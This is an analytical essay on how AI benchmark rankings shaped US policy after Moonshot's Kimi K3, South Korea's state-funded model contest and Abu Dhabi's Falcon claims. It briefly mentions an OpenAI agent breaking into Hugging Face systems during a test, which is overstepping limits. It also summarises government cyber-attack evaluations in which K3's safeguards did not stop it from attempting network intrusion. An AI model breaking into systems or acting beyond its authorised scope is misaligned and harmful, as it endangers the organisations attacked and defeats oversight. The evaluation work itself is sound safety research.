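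Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The model scored 55 on the index and came fourth, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra had 53 points, according to 송's (2026) article about Kimi's running costs on the South Korean news site Wikitree.

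Four days later Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of the index. GPT-6 Astra now had 57 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, which was Kimi both times, grew from 3 points on the Monday to 12 on the Tuesday.

Version 5 gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers, but its scores are weak evidence that Chinese models had been tuned to the public ones. The gap is widest on two tests that must be outside that 60%. These are HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult knowledge and reasoning questions worth 10% of the index, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks worth 15%. The four components that Artificial Analysis has described as private or held-out add up to 55%, so only a component worth 5% can bring the total to 60%. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 68% and 59%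 for Claude Opus 5.5, the leader. If the index is a plain weighted average, these two tests account for about 7 points of the 12-point gap.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also trailed on private tests, such as a set of hard physics problems where it scored 45% and GPT-6 Astra scored 72%. But its predecessor, Kimi K3, came second on AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work on large sets of files, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). It scored 1,543 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 1,574. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought Kimi K3 showed some brittleness that suggested tuning to benchmarks. Its second place on questions Moonshot had never seen is evidence that tuning isn't the whole explanation. A more likely reason for the jump from 3 points to 12 is that the new tests are hard enough to show differences that didn't appear on saturated tests.

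Alongside version 5, the company launched a Progress Index that tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American proprietary model by that measure, but trailed by 11 to 12 points on the main index. The same company's tests of the same model can therefore support both "three months behind" and "a fifth behind."

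### Unreleased models, cost and use

All these calculations rest on models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that its estimates may understate the gap between open and closed models, because leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The TOP500 supercomputer ranking has a similar weakness, since it omits machines whose owners don't submit results.

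OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement instead of the release would lengthen the Chinese lag in mid-December 2025 from eight months to twelve, although the version OpenAI first showed differed from the one it released.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives another example because it includes Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not put on general release. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 captured 21% of the available points, GPT-5.5 captured 41% and Mythos Preview captured 57%. GLM-5.2 therefore trails GPT-5.5 by 19 points before rounding, and Mythos Preview by 36. CAISI also ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability. That is the right test of what the companies possess,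 but ordinary users can do less with the models because the safeguards are on.

Chinese companies can hold models back too, and outsiders don't know how many they have. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* argues that the American and Chinese governments and their companies have no incentive to disclose progress or constraints, so the true state of the competition is rarely visible until some development reveals it. The measured gap is probably smaller than the real one at present, because Chinese developers have mostly released their best models as open weights, but this is a guess, since companies keep their unreleased models secret.

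A model can also be counted as open-weight before its weights are released. Artificial Analysis put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind when its weights were not yet out. Moonshot planned to release them on 4 November. The best two models that people could download at the time scored 32, a gap of 26 points.

None of the headline gaps account for cost, although it decides which models most people can use. On version 5 of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting, for $10.04 a task. At its lowest setting it cost $0.98 a task and scored 35, which is 11 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. The American lead at the top therefore depends partly on how much computing a customer is willing to buy. Some American models are cheap too, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 for $1.27 a task. Chinese models are not always cheaper, as Kimi K3 cost more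 to run on AA-Briefcase than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

The use of AI models depends at least as much on price as on benchmark rank. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) found that American systems still led on benchmarks in August, while Chinese laboratories were increasingly winning customers abroad because they charged less. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, processing about 85 trillion tokens. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

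A high score does not guarantee users. In late 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. After a month it had only a tenth as many downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as the older DeepSeek-R1 had after its first month.

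## How the Kimi K3 ranking was used in Washington in July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026, and within a day it ranked first on Arena's front-end coding list. Over the next week, people in and around the US government, many of whom had been through a similar episode eighteen months earlier, cited its success as a reason to regulate American AI companies less and restrict Chinese models more.

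### The DeepSeek precedent

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that ranked third on Arena's general list within days. DeepSeek's free app reached first place on Apple's US download chart. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

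In his newsletter post *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that DeepSeek's R1 was a good model that drew worldwide attention because several things coincided. People compared the computing cost of training an earlier DeepSeek model, about $6 million, with the entire budgets of American laboratories. The app was free and showed the model's reasoning, which was new to most users. DeepSeek had also released R1 just before a series of American models, and Mowshowitz says that within two weeks it was very clear that the American laboratories were still ahead. He thinks the fall in Nvidia's shares made little sense, since anyone who wants to run R1 has to buy chips.

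The policies that followed were inconsistent. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, says Congress, NASA and the departments of war, energy and commerce are among the bodies that have blocked their staff from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, replied that the law Congress passed covers only the models of DeepSeek and its parent company, and allows waivers. Both may be right, because an agency can restrict its own staff without a law.

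The government tightened its chip export rules and then loosened them. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, eased the rules for some more powerful chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse these exports to China with case-by-case review. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the change covered Nvidia's H200 and came with a 25% tariff and a cap on volume. Chinese companies had a better chance of buying advanced American chips a year after the DeepSeek panic.

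### From "rapidly erasing" to "erased"

The news site Axios gave three different accounts of Kimi K3's effect on the American AI lead in three days. On the day of release, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that China "appears to be rapidly erasing" the lead. On Friday, Axios reported that China had erased it. On Saturday, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described it as "all but erased".

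Friday's article based its claim about capability on two Arena lists. K3 was ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the front-end list, and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on the general text list. Neither result shows that K3 is better overall than the best American models, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* notes that K3 ranked considerably lower on the text list than on the front-end one. Moonshot's own announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, was more modest than the headline and said that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

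Axios opened its article by declaring that America's commanding lead was gone. Much further down, it included reasons for doubt, such as the distillation accusations and the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic were building.

The article also argued that K3 was cheaper, at 40% less than Opus 4.8. This comparison is a little favorable to K3, which was only about 10% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models ahead of it. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Artificial Analysis measured the average cost of a task at $0.95 for K3, $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5.

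Share prices fell, but far less than in January 2025, when Nvidia lost 17% on the day of the DeepSeek panic. Mowshowitz reports that Google fell 4.4%, SpaceX 3.1% and Nvidia a little over 2%, and that technology shares fell again on Friday. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO and the Hugging Face incident* (2026) attributes the July fall to K3, as most commentators did, but nobody has separated K3's effect from that of other news.

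As writers repeated the ranking, they made it sound broader than it was. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift — it's a Trojan horse* said that Arena had ranked K3 best in six of seven "key categories", including data analytics and content creation. All seven were subdivisions of the front-end coding list, but a reader would naturally take them for the main uses of AI and conclude that China led in nearly all of them. The article presented this result alongside CAISI's spring estimate that DeepSeek was eight months behind, which made a web design ranking appear to overturn a government measurement of general ability.

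### Sacks and the case against regulation

David Sacks, a former White House "AI czar", was in July co-chair of PCAST, the advisory council whose 2010 members had warned against using benchmark numbers to rank nations. On 17 July he wrote on X that K3's result was "concerning". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that he cited its first place on the front-end list, the first for a Chinese model, and its scores at or near the frontier on other benchmarks. He blamed American policy, writing that the country was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, and that "this is how you lose the AI race".

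The timing mattered because Washington was already arguing about such approval. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. Axios suggests that Sacks's post was a direct reply to that proposal.

K3's first place in front-end coding is poor evidence for Sacks's explanation. Anthropic's proposal was not law, so it cannot have slowed the American models that K3 overtook. Bans on data centres limit companies' computing power in later years, so they do little to explain the performance of models that were already finished. Axios points out that Sacks had held the same view for years before K3 appeared.

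He did have one good argument. Moonshot did not submit K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review, according to Mowshowitz, and American regulators cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. A rule that delays only American releases would lower American models' places on a public leaderboard even if the companies' research continued at the same speed. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because the legal position on releasing them was uncertain. If so, regulation had lowered American companies' places in the ranking, so the ranking was a bad guide to what they could build.

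Sacks was much more optimistic in a statement to Axios. He said the United States would win if it kept to President Trump's approach, which he called "pro-innovation, pro-infrastructure, pro-energy and pro-export", and that the danger lay in abandoning it for bureaucratic controls. In his post he had said the United States was losing because of regulation, so his recommendation was the same in both. It is hard to think of a benchmark result that would have counted against it, since he could have taken a Chinese lead as evidence that the rules were too heavy and an American lead as evidence that light rules work.

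Others saw K3 as support for other causes, and The Next Web's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose the AI race"* collects several of their reactions. The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm has backed OpenAI, agreed with Sacks and added that immigration policy was scaring talented people away. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, wanted Congress to investigate why American cloud companies were planning to spend about eight times as much as Chinese ones. Gavin Baker, an investment manager, thought K3 was bad for OpenAI and Anthropic but good for nearly everyone else, because cheaper models increase demand for power, chips and software.

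### The proposal to restrict Chinese models

Part of the administration drew a conclusion that fit poorly with Sacks's. By the following week Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had broken export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop K3. Neither company had publicly responded when *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) appeared later that month.

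None of these proposals was new. According to an Axios report that Mowshowitz quotes, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List in 2025. The White House had also considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who wanted to keep regulation light had blocked both ideas, and K3 revived them. Another group inside the government preferred to publicise possible hidden weaknesses in Chinese models and let cautious companies draw their own conclusions. Ball had predicted that approach, and many people online attacked him as though he had recommended it.

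Opponents of a ban also cited K3's strength. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3* argues that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage, because foreign developers would keep using the Chinese models, and that attackers abroad could still download the models. It adds that defenders also use them. After an OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face during a test that July, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as part of its response.

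Some of the pressure on Trump had little to do with which country had the best models. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) describes companies that preferred Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones. A government worried that its companies are losing customers has reason to act even if it is sure they make the best models.

### A test of hacking skills

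On 23 July CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint evaluation of K3 that covered only cyber skills. CAISI (2026) calls it preliminary. The agencies ran only selected tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, whose weights were not yet public.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 recently discovered flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model tries to progress through stages, from triggering a crash to running its own code on the target, which gives an attacker control. K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 never reached the final stage, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

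The other test simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A model has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best released American models had finished it in six or seven. The network had no defenders and was designed with a way through, so a real one should be harder to attack. CAISI still concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody had given it a way in, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

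K3 was 44 points behind on ExploitBench, a gap too large to be noise. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on the same benchmark in CAISI's separate report on that model, so a change of a few points between reports is normal. The agencies switched off the American models' safeguards, as CAISI had done for the GLM-5.2 report.

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K3 may show little about AI in general because it covered only cyber, and the combined cyber score came from ExploitBench alone. CAISI says its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, also covered software engineering, science and mathematics. One user quoted by Mowshowitz suggested that K3 is weak in cyber because American models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer who trains on their answers would pick up little hacking skill. Mowshowitz found this interesting but unproven. If it is right, K3's gap in cyber is wider than its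 gap in most other work.

Readers could still treat CAISI's K3 evaluation as a verdict on the whole race, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick had done with its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025. Shen wrote that the K3 result challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese AI. Treating it as a verdict on the race would repeat the previous week's mistake in the other direction. K3 was probably the best model in the world at designing web pages that people liked, but it was far behind at breaking into computers. Officials should have given more weight to the hacking result when judging how dangerous the model was, and to the web design result when judging whether American software companies might lose customers.

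UK AISI said it would run the same tests on K3 as on other open-weight models once Moonshot published the weights.

### Had China caught up?

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made the strongest claim. In his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", he argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind, and that the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks". Others soon repeated the estimate. On 20 July the subheading of Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* cited analysts who said K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks", and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce later put "couple of weeks" in a headline.

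Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had earlier traced the story of a superintelligence race mainly to American sources, replied "No it didn't" to the Axios headline, but added that K3 was undoubtedly impressive. Mowshowitz argued the point by describing a recurring pattern in which a Chinese model comes out, somebody cites an impressive benchmark, and commentators conclude that America's lead is gone. He counted ten potential moments of this kind between R1 and K3, and said that such reasoning had convinced much of Washington several times. He estimated that K3 trailed the closed American models by at least four months and most likely by six.

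The two sides were partly using different measures, and scaling01 applied both to K3. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 came third, scoring between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released those models 49 and 37 days earlier, so by this measure K3 was five to seven weeks behind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, K3's preliminary score of about 155.5 fell between those of two OpenAI models that were 5.3 and 4.4 months old. Fedasiuk's "weeks" and Mowshowitz's "at least four months" are therefore close to the first and second estimates, respectively.

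The analyst prefers the Epoch index because it estimates how hard each benchmark is, whereas agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight of the Artificial Analysis index. That preference seems right for judging a claim about frontier ability, which is what Fedasiuk's title made. The Artificial Analysis index may be the better guide to which model a company should buy, and scaling01 grants that it measures everyday usefulness well.

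Moonshot's choice of tests also helped K3. The company published 35 benchmark results, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks. None tested cyber skills, biology or very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them. When Epoch AI ran K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model seven months older.

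The Epoch figure also has weaknesses. It rested on results from a handful of benchmarks, some of them reported by Moonshot itself, and its 90% range ran from 153.9 to 158.2, wide enough to change the lag by a month or more. Later scores could have raised or lowered the figure.

Some observers took positions in between. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, thought K3 was roughly on the existing trend and so not a repeat of R1. Epoch's preliminary score supports Mollick's view, because it lay exactly on the trend line of earlier Chinese models. If K3 was on trend, the week's news revealed much less about China than the reaction implied.

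Counting unreleased models widens the gap again. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not make it generally available. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match the model's score around 23 December, 8.6 months after the announcement. That date is the least certain of the figures because it depends on converting Anthropic's version of the index into Epoch's.

Fedasiuk sounded less certain on 22 July. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, quotes him saying "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on". Chow lists the questions policymakers faced: how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. Knowing exactly how far Chinese models lag would not answer any of these questions, although a shorter lag makes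 all three feel more urgent.

### How Beijing used the moment

Moonshot released K3 on the eve of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where it promoted the model at a stand. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) notes that the release coincided with a speech there by President Xi Jinping. According to Mowshowitz, Xi backed open models but also stressed the need for control. Moonshot also had commercial reasons to want attention. After K3's success, it told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months.

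When Washington accused Chinese companies of copying American models and threatened sanctions and bans, Beijing called the accusations baseless and the threats "technological bullying", DW reports. It did not point to a leaderboard, which was sensible because a high rank does not refute a charge of copying. If anything, a high rank makes the alleged copying look more valuable.

The White House had accused China of distillation on an "industrial scale" in April, three months before K3. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that K3 often identified itself as Anthropic's Claude when users asked. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution and Ball both thought that distillation could not explain K3's quality, and Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center gave most of the credit to talent, infrastructure and resources. But Neaher also compared distillation to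 schools teaching pupils to pass tests, where scores may overstate how much the pupils have learned.

Chinese news outlets used rankings more than the official reply did, and they tended to cite American ones. China Daily quoted Stanford's figure for the gap that autumn, and Phoenix quoted Bloomberg's. American sources are more persuasive for this purpose because readers have little reason to suspect them of flattering Beijing. State media presented the LineShine supercomputer's first place as a triumph over sanctions. K3 was harder to present that way while Washington was alleging that Moonshot had built it with Nvidia chips.

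Mowshowitz guessed that the Chinese leadership knew it was behind and valued open models because they spread widely and bring prestige. Ball was surprised that Beijing still allowed companies to publish such capable models, and attributed this mostly to its failure to see how powerful AI might become. Neither had inside information, but both accounts fit what Beijing did in July, when it praised openness and left claims about who was winning to others.

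### What became policy

The main export measure to follow was a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting computing from data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers such chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China.

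The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. The total includes all the sites that a company runs as one system. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Because of the risk of diversion, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

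In its press release, BIS (2026) gives one reason for the remote-access controls: to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The release mentions no ranking, benchmark or Chinese model. It calls the United States the global leader in advanced computing without citing a measurement.

Most of the groundwork also came before K3:

- The January rule that eased exports of the H200 already required exporters to list remote users connected to China, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.
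- The House of Representatives had passed a Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 before the spring.
- On 31 May BIS reminded exporters that they needed licences to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces back to November 2023.

K3 may have sped up the remote access rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that the administration was preparing it by late August, about six weeks after the model's release. In July, Kratsios had alleged a connection between K3 and Nvidia chips, and the Treasury secretary had threatened sanctions. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule together. But The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as long-awaited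 and said it could help the department answer its critics. Morrison Foerster also places it in the context of worldwide attention to chip diversion and predictions of close scrutiny by Congress.

On this evidence, the ranking influenced the argument more than the rule. It gave Sacks an example for a post, gave officials a reason to reopen proposals that colleagues had blocked, and made it seem plausible that time was short. The rule targeted China's access to computing, as American export controls had since October 2022, and would have made sense to its supporters even if K3 had ranked tenth.

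## Governments that fund AI models to reach a rank

South Korea has come much closer than the United States to making public funding depend on a model's rank. Washington argued about Kimi K3's rank but set no such condition. In 2025 South Korea's science ministry began a contest to build a Korean foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that others can adapt, and set a target relative to the best models in the world. In 2026 the ministry used a commercial leaderboard to help decide which companies would keep their state-funded chips. The contest serves the official vision of a leap into the world's top three AI powers, set out in the national AI strategy committee's action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026).

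### Five teams and a 95% target

In June 2025, the ministry opened applications for the scheme, which it also called the "World Best LLM project" in a statement summarised by MLex (2025). According to The Asia Business Daily, teams had to aim for at least 95% of the performance of global models released in the previous six months. The six-month window meant the target would keep rising. Measuring performance as a percentage also requires a test and a scale, and the ministry later used several.

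Fifteen teams applied, and the ministry cut them to ten in July and five in August, Kyunghyang Shinmun reported. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, the cloud business of the internet company Naver, and NC AI led the five remaining teams. Kakao, KT and Motif Technologies, a small company, were among those eliminated. The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* lists the criteria as technical ability, goals, strategy and expected impact. The ministry gave credit to teams that planned to build their models from scratch and let other companies use them commercially. It offered data, money for recruiting researchers, and either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of the older H100s. It planned to eliminate one team every six months.

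### Which models count as Korean

The first round, which ended in January 2026, gave up to 40 marks for benchmarks, 35 for the opinions of ten outside experts and 25 for the experience of 49 specialist users, such as founders of AI start-ups. LG came first with 90.2 marks against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

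Of the 40 benchmark marks, ten came from tests by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, and 20 from 13 widely used public tests. The last ten seem to have depended on how each model compared with a target model that its own developer had chosen. LG and Upstage got full marks on this part. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) transcribes a session in which a reporter asked how close Korean models were to those of the global technology companies. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, replied that some teams had reached 100% or more of their chosen targets, but he conceded that a gap to the frontier remained. A team could therefore pass 95% of its target model's performance without being near the leading models.

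The ministry eliminated two teams instead of one. NC AI scored too low. Naver Cloud scored high enough to finish in the top four, according to Venture Square, but the ministry ruled that its model was not original. The dispute was over the encoder, which converts images or sound into numbers the rest of the model can process. Naver had taken its vision encoder from Qwen, an open model by China's Alibaba, and left the weights unchanged during training. The ministry required teams to reset the weights and train them themselves. Naver said that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the evaluation had already closed.

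A strict rule like this can lower performance, since a good encoder was available for free. The rule makes more sense if the state also wants credit for the result, because critics can attribute part of a "national" model with a Chinese component to Alibaba. Naver declined to appeal or reapply. In June it published its own vision encoder, described in NAVER's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026), and in September it won a state contract for a cybersecurity model over a group led by SK Telecom, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

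With a place to fill, the ministry held another call and chose Motif, which it had turned down six months earlier.

### How the top model on the index came last

For the second round the ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to test the four models on its Intelligence Index, which then combined nine tests. 서 (2026), in the Korean news site iNews24, called the result an upset. Motif's model came first and LG's, the winner in January, came last. The Korea Times (2026) reported that two weeks earlier LG had publicised an average of 70.1 over 24 benchmarks, up from 63.3 for its previous model. That average can't be compared directly with the index score because they use different tests, and only the index compared LG's model with its rivals.

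The index counted for 25 marks out of 100. The ministry divided scores by roughly four to convert them into marks. In the table, only Motif's 11.9 is an official figure. The last column shows a different conversion, in which the best team gets all 25 marks and the others get marks in proportion to their scores.

| Team | Index score | Marks, at about a quarter of the score | Marks if the best team got 25 |
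|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 11.9 | 25.0 |
| Upstage | 37 | about 9.3 | 19.7 |
| SK Telecom | 35 | about 8.8 | 18.6 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | about 7.8 | 16.5 |

On 18 August the ministry announced that Motif was out of the project. At the same briefing, Ryu said that the results strengthened Korea's position as one of the three leading AI powers, and the ministry noted that Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and was the best from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry used Motif's score as evidence of the country's rank while ending Motif's participation.

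Motif lost on the other sections. Its lead over LG on the index was worth only about four marks, while the best and worst teams differed by 2.4 marks in the expert review and 5 in the user tests, a combined gap of up to 7.4. Ryu said Motif had done somewhat worse on usability. With the conversion in the last column, Motif would have led LG by 8.5 marks on the index. The published averages and gaps imply that the two had almost equal marks on the NIA's tests, so Motif would have finished above LG and stayed in.

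No model comes near 100 on this index. The leader had 58 in October, on a later version. Dividing the index score by four was not unreasonable in itself, but it put much of the 25 marks out of every team's reach and narrowed the differences between the teams. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that Motif made this complaint in its formal objection. Motif also asked whether the user tests had been blind, since people might prefer a brand they knew, but said it did not want the result overturned. The ministry says the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance. It rejected the objection on 11 September.

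The ministry at first withheld the names of the category winners. It said that publicity after the first round had raised the winners' reputation beyond what their scores justified and could stigmatise the others. Critics replied that taxpayers were funding the contest, and two days later the ministry released the winners' names but not the total scores, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). LG had ranked first with the experts and the general public, and SK Telecom with the specialist users and on the NIA's tests. Upstage won no category but still advanced.

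The teams also faced a dispute over "benchmaxxing", the practice of training a model for particular tests. In July, an American data company, AfterQuery, had reportedly offered them data and methods for raising their scores on specific benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check, and it found no sign of systematic memorisation. 서 (2026) quotes an industry source who pointed out that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, not its training. This limits what the check could show, but nobody has published evidence that any team bought such help. Two of the surviving companies told iNews24 that the weights should change, and one of them argued that even a small model can raise its score by concentrating on particular tests.

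### A higher target and a bigger budget

The contest was modest in scale. The three remaining contestants are each getting about 1,000 chips for six months, worth around 120 billion won in total. Ryu said the ministry began to doubt the plan in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and that companies and experts agreed the competition had moved to a different level. By August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was asking whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense.

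In October the ministry announced a separate "frontier AI" project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, about 39 times the cost of those chips. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest for training data. The state would buy a stake instead of giving a grant, and private investors would also have to invest. A lawmaker put the private share at 11 trillion won.

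The new target is lower in one respect. Ryu said in a question-and-answer session that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic, but that a model close to China's best open ones was within reach (안, 2026, iNews24).

Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first meant to give the frontier work to the contest's two finalists, but dropped that plan because going from about 1,000 chips per company to more than 10,000 might look like favouritism. 서 (2026), who covered the hearing, reports that the project's legal form was still undecided. The contest continues, and its two finalists are due in February 2027. The frontier funding depends on a budget vote in December.

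Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the explanation that the world had changed. He wrote that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began, and that "what was lacking was our strategy". *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes Lee Seong-yeob, a Korea University professor, who doubted that two programmes were needed because companies and public bodies would choose the stronger model once it existed. Bae answered that many industries need cheap, fast and secure specialised models more than they need a huge one. That is a good reason to keep funding the smaller models, but meeting that need is a different goal from reaching 95% of the frontier.

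### Abu Dhabi's two claims

The United Arab Emirates used a leaderboard this way before South Korea did. In May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon-40B. The model took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and the institute soon advertised it as the world's top-ranked open model.

That leaderboard averaged four tests, including MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. It gave Llama 65B, a rival from Meta, 48.8% on MMLU, while Meta's own paper had reported about 63%. Researchers noticed, and in June Hugging Face explained the difference in a blog post. Three programs for running MMLU were in circulation, and they decided differently what a model's answer was:

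| Program | What it treats as the model's answer | Llama 65B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | The likeliest of the letters A, B, C and D | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| Stanford's HELM | The likeliest next token of all, which has to be the right letter | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| EleutherAI's Harness, early 2023 version | The option whose full text is likeliest | 48.8% | 52.7% |

The questions and the models were the same in every row. Llama was ahead by 7 or 8 points with two of the programs and behind by 4 with the third, which the leaderboard used. Hugging Face then moved to a version that followed the original method. The Abu Dhabi institute had reported a public ranking accurately, but its model's lead over Llama on this test depended on how the leaderboard's program was written.

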